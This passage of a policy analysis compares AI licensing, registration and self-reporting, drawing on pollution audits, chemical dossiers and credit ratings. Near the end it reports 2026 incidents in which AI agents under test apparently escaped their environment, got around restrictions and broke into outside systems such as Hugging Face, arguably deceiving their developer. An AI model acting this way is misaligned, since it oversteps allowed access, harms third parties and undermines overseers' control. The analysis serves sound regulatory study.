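Massengill could have filed an honest report of every test it ran, and an auditor could have confirmed it. The threat of a penalty might have made the company more careful, but penalties work badly when the harm far exceeds what the company is worth. In the earlier invented example, a pandemic cost $10 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could lose at most a tenth of that, so it would take too little care even if it calculated its own risks perfectly. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) reports that support for licensing reflects a similar worry about relying on liability, which applies only after someone has been hurt.

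This argument alone isn't enough to establish that a licence is better than a standard. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a required test before anyone is hurt, and both ARI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act would let officials halt a dangerous model. But officials would have to learn of the danger in time. If a company publishes a model's weights on Monday, an order on Friday to withdraw them will achieve very little. A licence has its clearest advantage at irreversible steps like this.

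### From a register to a permit

Some early supporters of licensing also wanted registration, but for a limited purpose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, a separate process to set safety standards, and mechanisms to make developers comply with them. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Gillian Hadfield, who proposed a national register the same year.

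Anderljung and colleagues present licensing as one of several ways to make developers comply with safety standards. A government could require a licence to release a model, and possibly to develop one, or it could instead give a supervisory authority the power to find and punish violations. Anderljung and colleagues warn against both overregulating and moving too slowly, and they don't claim to know exactly how much regulation is right.

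"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" explains why a company's own assurance is not enough. A model may have a dangerous ability that its developer did not expect or detect, safeguards on a released model may fail, and copies may spread quickly. The paper therefore proposes that the results of a risk assessment determine whether a company releases a model without restrictions, with added safeguards or not at all. A licence could also carry conditions, which would give the regulator options between full approval and refusal.

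Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in September 2023 that combined registration with licensing. According to Guha and colleagues, an independent oversight body would license companies that wanted to deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk situations. Each company would have to supply information about its models and run programmes for risk management, data governance, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. The body could also audit the company.

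Those audits would let officials check the company's reports for themselves. But unless the oversight body also decided which test results were unacceptable, a company could run every required programme, get an alarming result and still qualify for its licence.

### Permission at two points

*Certified Safe* deals with test results more directly. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. The adapted process would apply to any model that a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power.

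Before training, the developer would need a "Training Authorization" from the regulator. The authorization would specify the model's details, a timetable and estimates of how its abilities would develop. The regulator would also verify that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. Checking before training could prevent some failures that a licence for release would miss. Smith gives the example of a poorly protected computing cluster, from which a rival country could steal a model before its developer released it.

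The regulator could check the estimates against the model's actual results during training. Suppose a developer expects its half-trained model to complete 20% of a set of practical biology tasks, and it completes 60%. The model may still be harmless, but the developer evidently does not understand how quickly it is improving. The regulator would have a good reason to look more closely before training continues.

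During training, the regulator and the developer would write the "Certification Basis", a list of requirements the model must meet before release. The regulator would specify the requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the developer proposed a trial as small as the earlier one with 100 novices in each group, the regulator could object before anyone ran it.

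After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results against the list. A model that passed would receive a "deployment card" stating where and how the developer could legally deploy it and what safeguards and monitoring had to continue. The staff in the earlier invented claim would also have to wait for approval, because *Certified Safe* counts unapproved use inside the company as a violation.

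Permission could lapse or be conditional. If a developer switched off the required monitoring, it would no longer meet the terms of the model's card, and the regulator could order it to stop deploying the model. Like Hadfield's off-switch, such an order would do little about a model whose weights were already public.

*Certified Safe* estimated in 2024 that the most capable models cost over $100 million to train and projected a cost of $1 billion by 2027. Under this timetable, a developer would spend much of that money before it knew the full list of requirements. Officials would then come under heavy pressure to agree to requirements that the finished model could meet. They could reduce the pressure by setting a few requirements before training began and adding others only if the model developed unexpected abilities.

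Smith would also consider requiring a licence for the data centre. In his example, Microsoft would need approval to host frontier training, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A single licence with conditions at each stage could serve the same purpose with less paperwork.

### Hassabis's review before release

Executives of the leading developers now support some form of outside testing, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in June 2026 that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. Anthropic's later draft bill would leave that decision to a judge. Khan points out that under the plan OpenAI published the same month, the evaluator could not block a release.

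In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, used *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to propose a body that would begin with voluntary reviews. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of its funding, and independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. The body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to run those relevant to national security. Hassabis hoped it would be operating by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

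President Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme for hacking risks on 2 June, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The table compares it with the other two.

| | *Certified Safe* | Hassabis's proposal | June 2026 executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those planned to exceed a computing threshold | Those that reach set scores on benchmarks | Those that the director of the National Security Agency designates for their hacking ability |
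| Is permission needed before training? | Yes | No | No |
| What happens before release? | The model must meet every requirement on an agreed list | A voluntary review of up to 30 days; later, a compulsory pass for the US market | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model |
| Who can refuse? | The regulator | Nobody at first; later, the new body | Nobody |

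Thirty days is a maximum in both voluntary schemes, so a developer that handed over its model five days before release would still count as taking part. The testers would then have little time to do more than repeat the developer's own tests.

Hassabis would make the review compulsory once the tests had proved "effective and robust". Developers would then have to pass it before deploying a frontier model in the United States, which amounts to a licence for release. He says this could happen quickly but doesn't say who would decide when the tests were ready. The developers who pay for the body would have an interest in delaying that decision, because the review would stay voluntary until then.

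The proposal also would not stop staff from using a model before the review. A developer can run the benchmarks that define a frontier model only once it has a model to test, so they can't determine whether it needs permission to train. Hassabis does suggest that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the situation became serious enough, so that no developer would have to slow down alone.

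His tests could become more informative than a developer's report. The body would update them perhaps every three months and eventually keep some questions secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. It would also look for signs that a model was deceiving its testers or trying to get around its safeguards. If the reviewers run such tests themselves, they need not rely on a company's account of what its model can do.

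### A licence that nobody can refuse

A licence gives a regulator little control if the regulator has to accept whatever the developer reports. Suppose the application has a box for biological testing, and the official must grant the licence whenever the developer fills it in. A developer could then write that it tests every model and receive a licence that shows only that it has registered.

Even the power to refuse permission may mean little if officials rely on self-certification. A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would require licences for dominant online platforms, including AI companies that met its thresholds for users and sales. Guha and colleagues report that senior executives would have to certify each year that their company obeyed the law's many requirements. Signing gives executives a personal reason to ask questions inside the company. But unless the licensing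 office investigated, it would not know whether the company had complied.

A licence granted without proper safety tests could mislead customers even more than a register's logo. An official stamp based on the laboratory's tests of flavour and fragrance would have made Massengill's poisonous product look better without making it any safer.

Deadlines for regulators can also weaken a licensing requirement. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and it did not let officials run or verify tests of whether a drug worked. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly abroad. If an AI law treated silence as approval after 30 days, a developer could benefit from sending a long, confusing application to an overworked office. Treating silence as refusal would avoid this, but it would let a slow office block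 a harmless model.

The number of refusals is weak evidence of whether a licence requirement is just a formality, since companies may improve a model or withdraw an application when they expect to fail. A better sign would be how often officials made developers take further steps, such as repeating weak tests or adding safeguards. If they did so regularly, the requirement would have some effect even if every applicant eventually received a licence.

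### Criteria and capacity

Guha and colleagues mainly object that nobody has good criteria for granting a licence. Officials can design a useful crash test because they know how people drive cars, but a developer may not know at release what customers will do with a general-purpose model.

A regulator could avoid part of this difficulty by basing licences only on tests for a few catastrophic dangers. It could test whether a model helped people make a pathogen without knowing whether the model gave good tax advice. The tests for those dangers are still immature, but that is equally a problem for safety standards without a licence, because an examiner who rejects a developer's framework also needs a view of what a good test looks like.

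An examiner can leave an unclear case until better evidence appears, but a licensing official has less freedom to wait because the applicant needs an answer. Without good criteria, the official has to either approve a model that may be dangerous or hold back one that may be harmless. Legislators could choose which mistake to risk by deciding who bears the burden of proof when a biological trial is inconclusive.

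Guha and colleagues also ask when an updated model needs a new licence. A company that had to reapply for every update might leave a security flaw unfixed. The FDA has begun to explore letting one approval cover certain later changes to an AI medical device. A frontier developer could similarly agree on a set of permitted changes, repeat the biological test after each one, and reapply only if the result changed by more than an agreed amount. Updates are also an issue under ordinary standards, but there a developer can usually install a fix first and document it afterwards.

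A licensing agency would need scarce experts to write criteria, judge applications, watch for violations and withdraw licences. The FDA's approval of 950 AI medical devices by August 2024 shows that government can license some AI products, but Guha and colleagues caution that frontier models are very different from narrow-purpose medical systems. *Certified Safe* replies that the agency would have few applications to judge, because few companies can afford to train models that would need a licence. That is true for now, but many more models could need one if training becomes cheaper.

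Staff shortages weaken both licensing and standards enforced without it. An understaffed licensing office either delays every developer or starts approving applications without reading them properly, while an understaffed inspectorate misses violations.

Developers may also try to stay outside the rules. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. An AI developer might stop training just under a computing threshold, or adjust a model to score badly on the benchmarks that would classify it as frontier. Hassabis expects some companies to want the prestige of the classification, which might slightly reduce this avoidance. Every scheme with a threshold has this problem, including a register, but companies have more reason to avoid licensing than registration.

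Guha and colleagues doubt that regulating models is the best way to prevent biological attacks, and suggest that closer control of laboratories and suppliers of dangerous materials might do more. Their objection applies to every kind of AI regulation, and a government could do both. But it is a good reason to ask how much a licence would reduce the danger, particularly if controlling laboratories and suppliers would cost less.

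### Competition and delay

Licensing could protect the companies that already dominate the market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. A new company would have to pay for much of this before selling its first frontier model. Guha and colleagues add that special interests can capture licensing, and they cite research linking lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that states license health occupations.

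To warn about the cost of entry, Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers all research and development, so it does not show how much of the cost comes from the approval process. Training a frontier model is already too expensive for most startups, and Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. But if small companies learned to build powerful models cheaply, an exemption based on benchmark scores would cover fewer of their models unless the body raised the score limit to match.

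Safety standards without a licence also favour companies that can afford compliance staff, and established companies can influence those standards. These problems are more serious with a licence because it can keep a competitor out altogether. Hassabis's proposal is particularly vulnerable to industry influence, since the industry would fund the body and developers would at first be consulted on its tests. Giving independent experts seats on the body and writing the tests without the developers would help, provided that the experts outnumbered the industry's allies and had enough staff of their own.

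The objection about delay applies mostly to licensing, though ARI's plan to halt deployment during disputes could also delay a release. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications fell to 10.1 months, though researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. Even ten months would be far too long for a model that its developer might replace within a year.

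The American government has already had to bargain over much shorter periods. The June order's 30-day window replaced a 90-day one that officials had considered, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies worried the longer window could delay products and prevent them from sharing models with allied countries for safety testing.

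Whether a review is worth a 30-day delay depends heavily on the danger. In the earlier invented example, a model brought $20 billion in benefits over a year, so a 30-day delay would cost about $1.6 billion. If the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and even a perfect review would cost more than it saved. If the chance were one in 100, the expected loss would be $100 billion, and a review that removed only 2% of the risk would be worthwhile.

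Officials could shorten the wait by working alongside the developer, as in the FAA-style process that *Certified Safe* proposes. By the end of training, they would already know the model's details and have agreed on the experiments. This would not reduce the evidence, but it would require more staff earlier.

### What the June 2026 order leaves open

Some officials had compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI" before the White House produced a draft in May, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The June order moved away from that idea, stating that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models.

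The clause prevents officials from using that section of the order as authority for a licensing scheme. Tech Policy Press and The Washington Times both describe it as a prohibition, but it does not ban such schemes altogether, and a president could not use an executive order to stop Congress from passing a licensing law. The order shows that the administration did not want compulsory licensing in June, mainly, according to its opening section, because it did not want to burden innovation. The order contains no evidence about whether a licence would work.

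The clause does not mention safety standards or compulsory audits, so it is not a direct objection to either, but the same political resistance to burdensome rules could still block them. The voluntary scheme would also be a poor substitute for standards or audits outside hacking, because the government designates models only for their hacking ability. The scheme would not cover a model that gave real help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

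The administration has nevertheless held up models without a licensing law. Axios reports that concerns about hacking led it to improvise twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI complains that officials do not publish their criteria. Congress could improve on this without requiring a licence for every model. It could specify who may delay a release, what evidence they need, and how soon the developer must receive a decision it can challenge in court.

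## What happened when other industries were regulated through self-reports

Supporters of a bare register and supporters of licensing disagree partly about a factual question, how far officials can believe what a company writes about itself. The AI laws are too new to provide evidence on this. But governments have relied on companies' own reports in other industries for decades, and in a few cases someone later checked those reports.

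Checks on self-reports mostly found them less reliable than they appeared. Sometimes people had invented figures, and sometimes they had left out data that the law required. Hedge funds are an important exception, because their reporting improved with little enforcement.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with ones that independent engineers took at the same outlets, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.

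Where plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors' readings differed widely from the engineers'. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

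Many auditors probably never took the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Even some very clean plants seem to have received a made-up figure just under the limit, perhaps because inventing a figure was cheaper than documenting a low one. The reports therefore made it hard to identify clean plants as well as dirty ones.

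Gujarat already had rules meant to prevent this. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any who filed false reports. But the regulator thought the reports were useless and gave most only a cursory look. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, complaining that the regulator did not follow them up, but lost the case.

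Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system. They gave each of these plants a randomly chosen auditor, whom they paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending partly on their accuracy.

Under the new system, auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors reporting 39% of chimney readings as just below the limit when the engineers found 14% in that range.

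The plants also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, mainly in their waste water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% where the excess was less than half the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed the behaviour of plants that expected the regulator to act on them.

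Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and even with rechecks, an auditor who needs the plant to rehire him has a reason to stay lenient. If this argument is right, a rule that only stops AI developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result would achieve much less than the whole package did.

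The experiment lasted two years and covered small and medium-sized plants in two regions. Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been especially likely not to file. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

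Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but introduced them only in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of public programmes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines make random assignment compulsory.

### Chemical files in Europe

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, is a good test of how much a completeness check misses. Companies that make or import at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before they can sell it. They submit a dossier on its hazards, and larger quantities require more data.

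The agency checks every dossier for completeness, partly by computer and partly by hand. According to ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024), the manual part "does not assess the quality of information". Most dossiers pass the check. For the first registration deadline, at the end of 2010, ECHA (2011) reported granting registration numbers to 20,175 of 20,723 dossiers, or about 97%.

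Officials later examined the content of a small share of those dossiers. By the end of 2013 they had finished with just over 1,000, and 69% fell short of the law on at least one point. The agency's director of evaluation, Leena Ylä-Mononen, gave these figures at a workshop at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, according to the institute's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) shows even worse results for 2016, when 183 new checks led to 168 requests for missing information.

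The agency had not picked most of the 1,000 dossiers at random, so the 69% figure can't be applied to all dossiers. If the agency had found every deficient dossier, the true share would be just over 3%. It was almost certainly higher, but these figures can't show by how much.

German authorities also ran reviews. One, *REACH Compliance*, published by the environment ministry (BMUV), screened 1,932 dossiers for chemicals that companies make or import at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. In 42% of them, the reviewers could not reach a verdict on at least one required piece of hazard information. Usually the company had submitted data on a supposedly similar chemical or argued that it could skip a test.

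*REACH Compliance* (2020), a review by the environment agency Umweltbundesamt, covered chemicals in the 100-to-1,000-tonne band and counted individual entries for each type of hazard data instead of whole dossiers. On average, 24% of entries broke the rules, 31% complied and another 31% were too complex to settle within the project. The reviewers could check entries against official guidelines for laboratory methods, but anyone judging an AI developer's reasons for skipping a biological test will have much less to check them against.

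Companies received a registration number whether or not the data in their dossiers were good. A deficient dossier doesn't mean that the company lied or that its chemical is dangerous. Often nobody had yet produced the data to show whether the chemical was dangerous.

The strongest European results came after officials asked companies for more information. An ECHA presentation covering about ten years of this work lists 4,170 requests for information. By then the agency had closed 1,442 evaluations, and in 1,235 of them (86%) the company had ended up with compliant information. This supports the argument for starting with a register, since officials knew whom to ask and most companies eventually complied. But the officials could also order companies to answer, a power that New York's act does not expressly give its new office.

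The checks were slow. Over those ten years the agency examined 1,780 dossiers to varying degrees, and at that rate the dossiers from the first deadline alone would take 116 years. The European Commission (2019) proposed raising the minimum share of dossiers checked in each tonnage band from 5% to 20%. According to a July 2026 summary in EU Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports*, the quality of dossiers has improved, but many substances still await a full evaluation roughly two decades after the law took effect.

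### Rating agencies that choose their own methods

Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and S&P, grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. American law lets these agencies choose their own methods and then requires them to follow those methods, much as California law does with frontier AI developers.

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 requires a rating agency that wants official recognition to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose its procedures. It forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress added an annual examination of whether each agency follows its own policies and methods.

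The SEC used these powers against S&P in a case over bonds backed by commercial mortgages. It accused S&P of telling investors in 2011 that it used one method for an important calculation while actually using a looser one. To settle the charges, S&P agreed in January 2015 to pay the SEC $58 million and stop rating a common type of these bonds for a year.

A company can therefore face serious consequences for departing from its own plan. In this case they went far beyond California's maximum penalty for an AI developer, which is $1 million per violation. But S&P's offence was saying it used one method while using a looser one. If it had published the looser method and followed it, the SEC could not have objected that the method was too lenient.

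The company must also have a plan specific enough to enforce. SEC staff examined the three largest credit rating agencies after the mortgage market collapsed and reported in 2008 that none had specific written procedures for rating securities built from home loans. California and New York at least require AI developers to write their procedures down.

The rating failures before the crisis are weak evidence about the present arrangement, because the agencies registered only in September 2007, when most of the damage was done. They are better evidence about relying on reputation, since a handful of famous firms dominated the market and each supposedly had too much to lose from bad ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one agency, where an internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that issued the ratings. The size of the gap between the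 two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

They also cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study tests the annual examinations, and Congress introduced those along with other reforms, so their effect is hard to isolate.

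### Food labels and company accounts

A regulator that checks too little may not know how bad the reports are. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, raised this problem in a 1994 warning about food labels that Guha and colleagues cite.

The GAO's complaint was that officials would have no good way of telling whether most of the labels were wrong. It did not find that most of them were. A random sample of about 400 labels is enough to estimate the share of wrong ones to within five percentage points, so the information would have been fairly cheap to get. Following up complaints can expose particular offenders but can't produce that estimate. In 2008 the GAO still reported that the Food and Drug Administration had little assurance that companies complied with the labelling laws.

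Most food companies may well have printed accurate labels all along. A competitor or a consumer group can buy a box of cereal and have a laboratory test it, which gives companies some reason to be careful. Outsiders can check many claims about a released AI model in the same way, but they can't check a developer's internal tests like this.

Company accounts offer a better way to separate the effect of a reporting rule from the effect of enforcing it. In the mid-2000s, many countries made listed companies adopt the same international accounting standards, but only some strengthened enforcement at the same time. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) compared changes in share trading between the two groups, because shares tend to be easier and cheaper to trade when investors trust what companies report.

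"Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement" (2013) found that shares became easier to trade after countries adopted international accounting standards, but that this improvement was concentrated in five European countries that had also made substantial changes to enforcement, such as proactive reviews of companies' accounts. Countries that adopted the standards without such changes saw little benefit, even if their legal systems were already strong. Shares also became easier to trade for companies that faced stricter enforcement but did not switch standards at that time.

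This is fairly strong evidence that a new reporting rule can do very little by itself. However, the five countries that strengthened enforcement were not chosen at random, and they may have differed from the others in other ways that year. Ease of trading is also only an indirect sign of accuracy. Investors might have trusted the accounts more because a new enforcement body existed, even if companies prepared them much as before.

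### Hedge funds and their investors

The most useful counterexample comes from Colleen Honigsberg, a law professor and one of Guha's co-authors. In *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (2019), she studied a period when the United States changed its rules several times on which funds had to register and disclose information. This let her compare funds affected by a change with funds that were not.

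One study estimated how often funds misreported their returns by looking for suspicious patterns in the figures they reported. Misreporting fell when funds became subject to disclosure rules, even without enforcement action. The rules seem to have worked partly by changing how funds ran themselves. Some funds hired an auditor for the first time or switched to a different one, and their reporting then became more accurate.

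Supporters of disclosure can reasonably take encouragement from this. A fund manager who has to tell investors who audits the fund may not want to admit that nobody does. California and New York similarly require AI developers to say how they use outside evaluators, and a developer that used none might hire one to avoid the embarrassment of saying so.

But hedge fund investors are mostly wealthy people and institutions, such as pension funds. They know what an auditor does, they can lose a lot if the reported returns are false, and many can withdraw their money when they become suspicious. They did work that a regulator would otherwise have had to do. Disclosure also helped partly because it brought in auditors, so the study only weakly supports relying on a company's unchecked word.

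### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

None of these cases gives a usable estimate of how often AI developers misreport. Duflo and colleagues chose a system that regulators, auditors and factories already agreed was failing, so there is no reason to expect 29% of developers' claims to be false too. The cases are more useful for showing what made false reports easy to file and what deterred them, and the table compares frontier AI with them on those points.

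| Industry | Who is hurt by a false report? | Can they punish the company as customers? | Can an outsider repeat the measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories | People living nearby | No | Yes, with prompt access to the plant |
| European chemicals | Workers and the public | Rarely | Yes, by repeating laboratory studies |
| Credit ratings | Investors | Only partly, because borrowers usually pay | No, but later defaults expose some errors |
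| Food labels | Shoppers | Yes, if they find out | Yes, by buying the product |
| Company accounts | Investors | Yes, by selling their shares | Only with access to the books |
| Hedge funds | Investors | Often, by withdrawing money | Partly, from patterns in returns |
| Frontier AI | Possibly anyone | Mostly not | Yes for many claims about a released model, no for most internal tests |

The small number of frontier developers would make their reports easier to check. European officials had more than 20,000 dossiers from a single deadline, and American officials had half a million food labels. With enough staff and the necessary legal power, an AI regulator with five large developers could read every safety framework closely each year and ask questions about it, instead of leaving 95% of the files unexamined.

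Some kinds of dishonesty are also harder to spot when there are few reports. In Gujarat, the false readings stood out because hundreds of them clustered just below a legal limit. If an AI developer reports that a model scored slightly below the level that would require the company to add safeguards, the score may be genuine. Five companies releasing a few models a year will not produce enough scores to reveal a suspicious cluster.

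A regulator could still use Gujarat's random rechecks by applying them to claims within one company. Suppose a developer makes 50 checkable claims, five of them false, and an inspector thoroughly examines ten at random. The inspector has about a 69% chance of catching at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, the chance falls to 20%. Random checks may worry a company that exaggerates routinely, but they would probably miss a single lie about the most important test. An inspector should therefore check the most important claims every time.

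AI developers also attract far more attention than a dye works in Surat. Journalists cover their policy changes, researchers probe their released models, and employees can take concerns to an attorney general. This scrutiny should make crude fabrication riskier than it was in Gujarat. But the rating agencies were also few, famous and closely watched, and outsiders could see their ratings but not their internal doubts about them. Outsiders have similar difficulty finding out whether a developer ran a test before release, and how the test went if it did.

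The largest difference from hedge funds is who bears the harm. A bank that buys access to an AI model cares whether it works, and probably whether it will leak the bank's data. The bank has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because it would bear only a tiny share of the damage. If a competitor's model is slightly better or cheaper, weak testing for biological risks is unlikely to stop the bank from switching. People harmed by a pandemic, or by an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, may never have been the developer's customers, in which case they can't respond by switching to a competitor.

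In that respect frontier AI is closer to the Gujarat factories, where the people breathing the smoke had no say in who audited the plant. Some customers and investors do have reason to care about harm to others. A shareholder could lose heavily if a model caused a disaster, and a large cloud company may not want its name attached to one. But they would lose only their investment or some of their reputation, which could be a small part of the total harm.

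Events are also less likely to correct a false report from an AI developer in time. Bond defaults eventually exposed many of the bad ratings, and hedge fund investors usually learn what their holdings are worth when they ask for their money back. But years without a biological attack would be weak evidence that a developer's test was any good.

There is less evidence on whether a regulator can judge the quality of a safety test. Gujarat's engineers repeated a measurement with a known method and compared the result with a legal limit. That is similar to checking whether an AI developer ran its fifty textbook questions and reported the answers honestly. The European chemicals reviews were more like checking whether those questions were a good test, and they left nearly a third of entries undecided even with established laboratory methods. An AI regulator should expect to leave a larger share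 undecided, at least at first, and would need a rule for what a developer may do while its case is undecided.

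## What AI developers' own reports have revealed and missed

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the developers often disclosed these incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

The best-known incident is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The same month, Anthropic admitted that its models had got into three outside organisations (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The table gives the dates for these and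 two other incidents, and shows the delay as a range where the exact day is uncertain.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | How it became known | Delay after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June | August | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 72 to 101 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Traced to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | 3 days, then 8 |
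| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Google | May | By September | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | 93 to 152 days |

There was at least one more incident. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A victim or a journalist first revealed three of these five incidents. Because the five include only incidents that became public, they can't show what share of incidents developers keep secret.

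### When the reporting clocks would start

In both California and New York, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on when the developer learns of it. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened.

In the Medicare case, the Australian government heard between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of the breach. That delay would have missed a 72-hour deadline, and would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI discovered the breach on or after 26 August. The long delays at Anthropic and Google don't by themselves show that either company would have missed a deadline, because the time limit would have run only from when the company found out.

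OpenAI looks much better on the Hugging Face attack, since it went public a day after tracing the attack to its agents. But under New York's wording, the 72-hour period could begin earlier. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If those signs had given OpenAI good reason to believe this on 1 July, the 72 hours would have ended on 4 July, a week before the attack began, and the company might have stopped the agents in time. OpenAI would surely dispute what it had reason to believe on that date, and officials would need its internal records to settle this.

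All this applies only if the law covers the incident, which it probably doesn't. Arnold and Llerena point out that Illinois defines a critical safety incident exactly as California and New York do, and Hugging Face's losses fall far short of the harm that three of the four categories require. The fourth category covers models that deceive their developer, and Arnold and Llerena apply its three conditions to the attack.

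Arnold and Llerena think the agents arguably deceived OpenAI. The agents got around restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen information, but they may just have used every available means to finish the task. OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and apparently had not planned for an attack on a real company, so any deception arguably also took place outside a test designed to provoke it. The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage somewhat, and Arnold and Llerena think the attack was far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the law is aimed at.

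California's emergency office was firmer, with a deputy director telling legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that came to light over the summer triggered California's law. The same definition would apply to the Medicare and Google incidents, so unless they injured someone, they would count only as cases of dangerous deception.

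A developer therefore has to know a great deal about an incident before it can tell whether the incident must be reported. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because reports are meant to produce that information. They would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking or biological abilities, or a security failure, even if nobody has been hurt.

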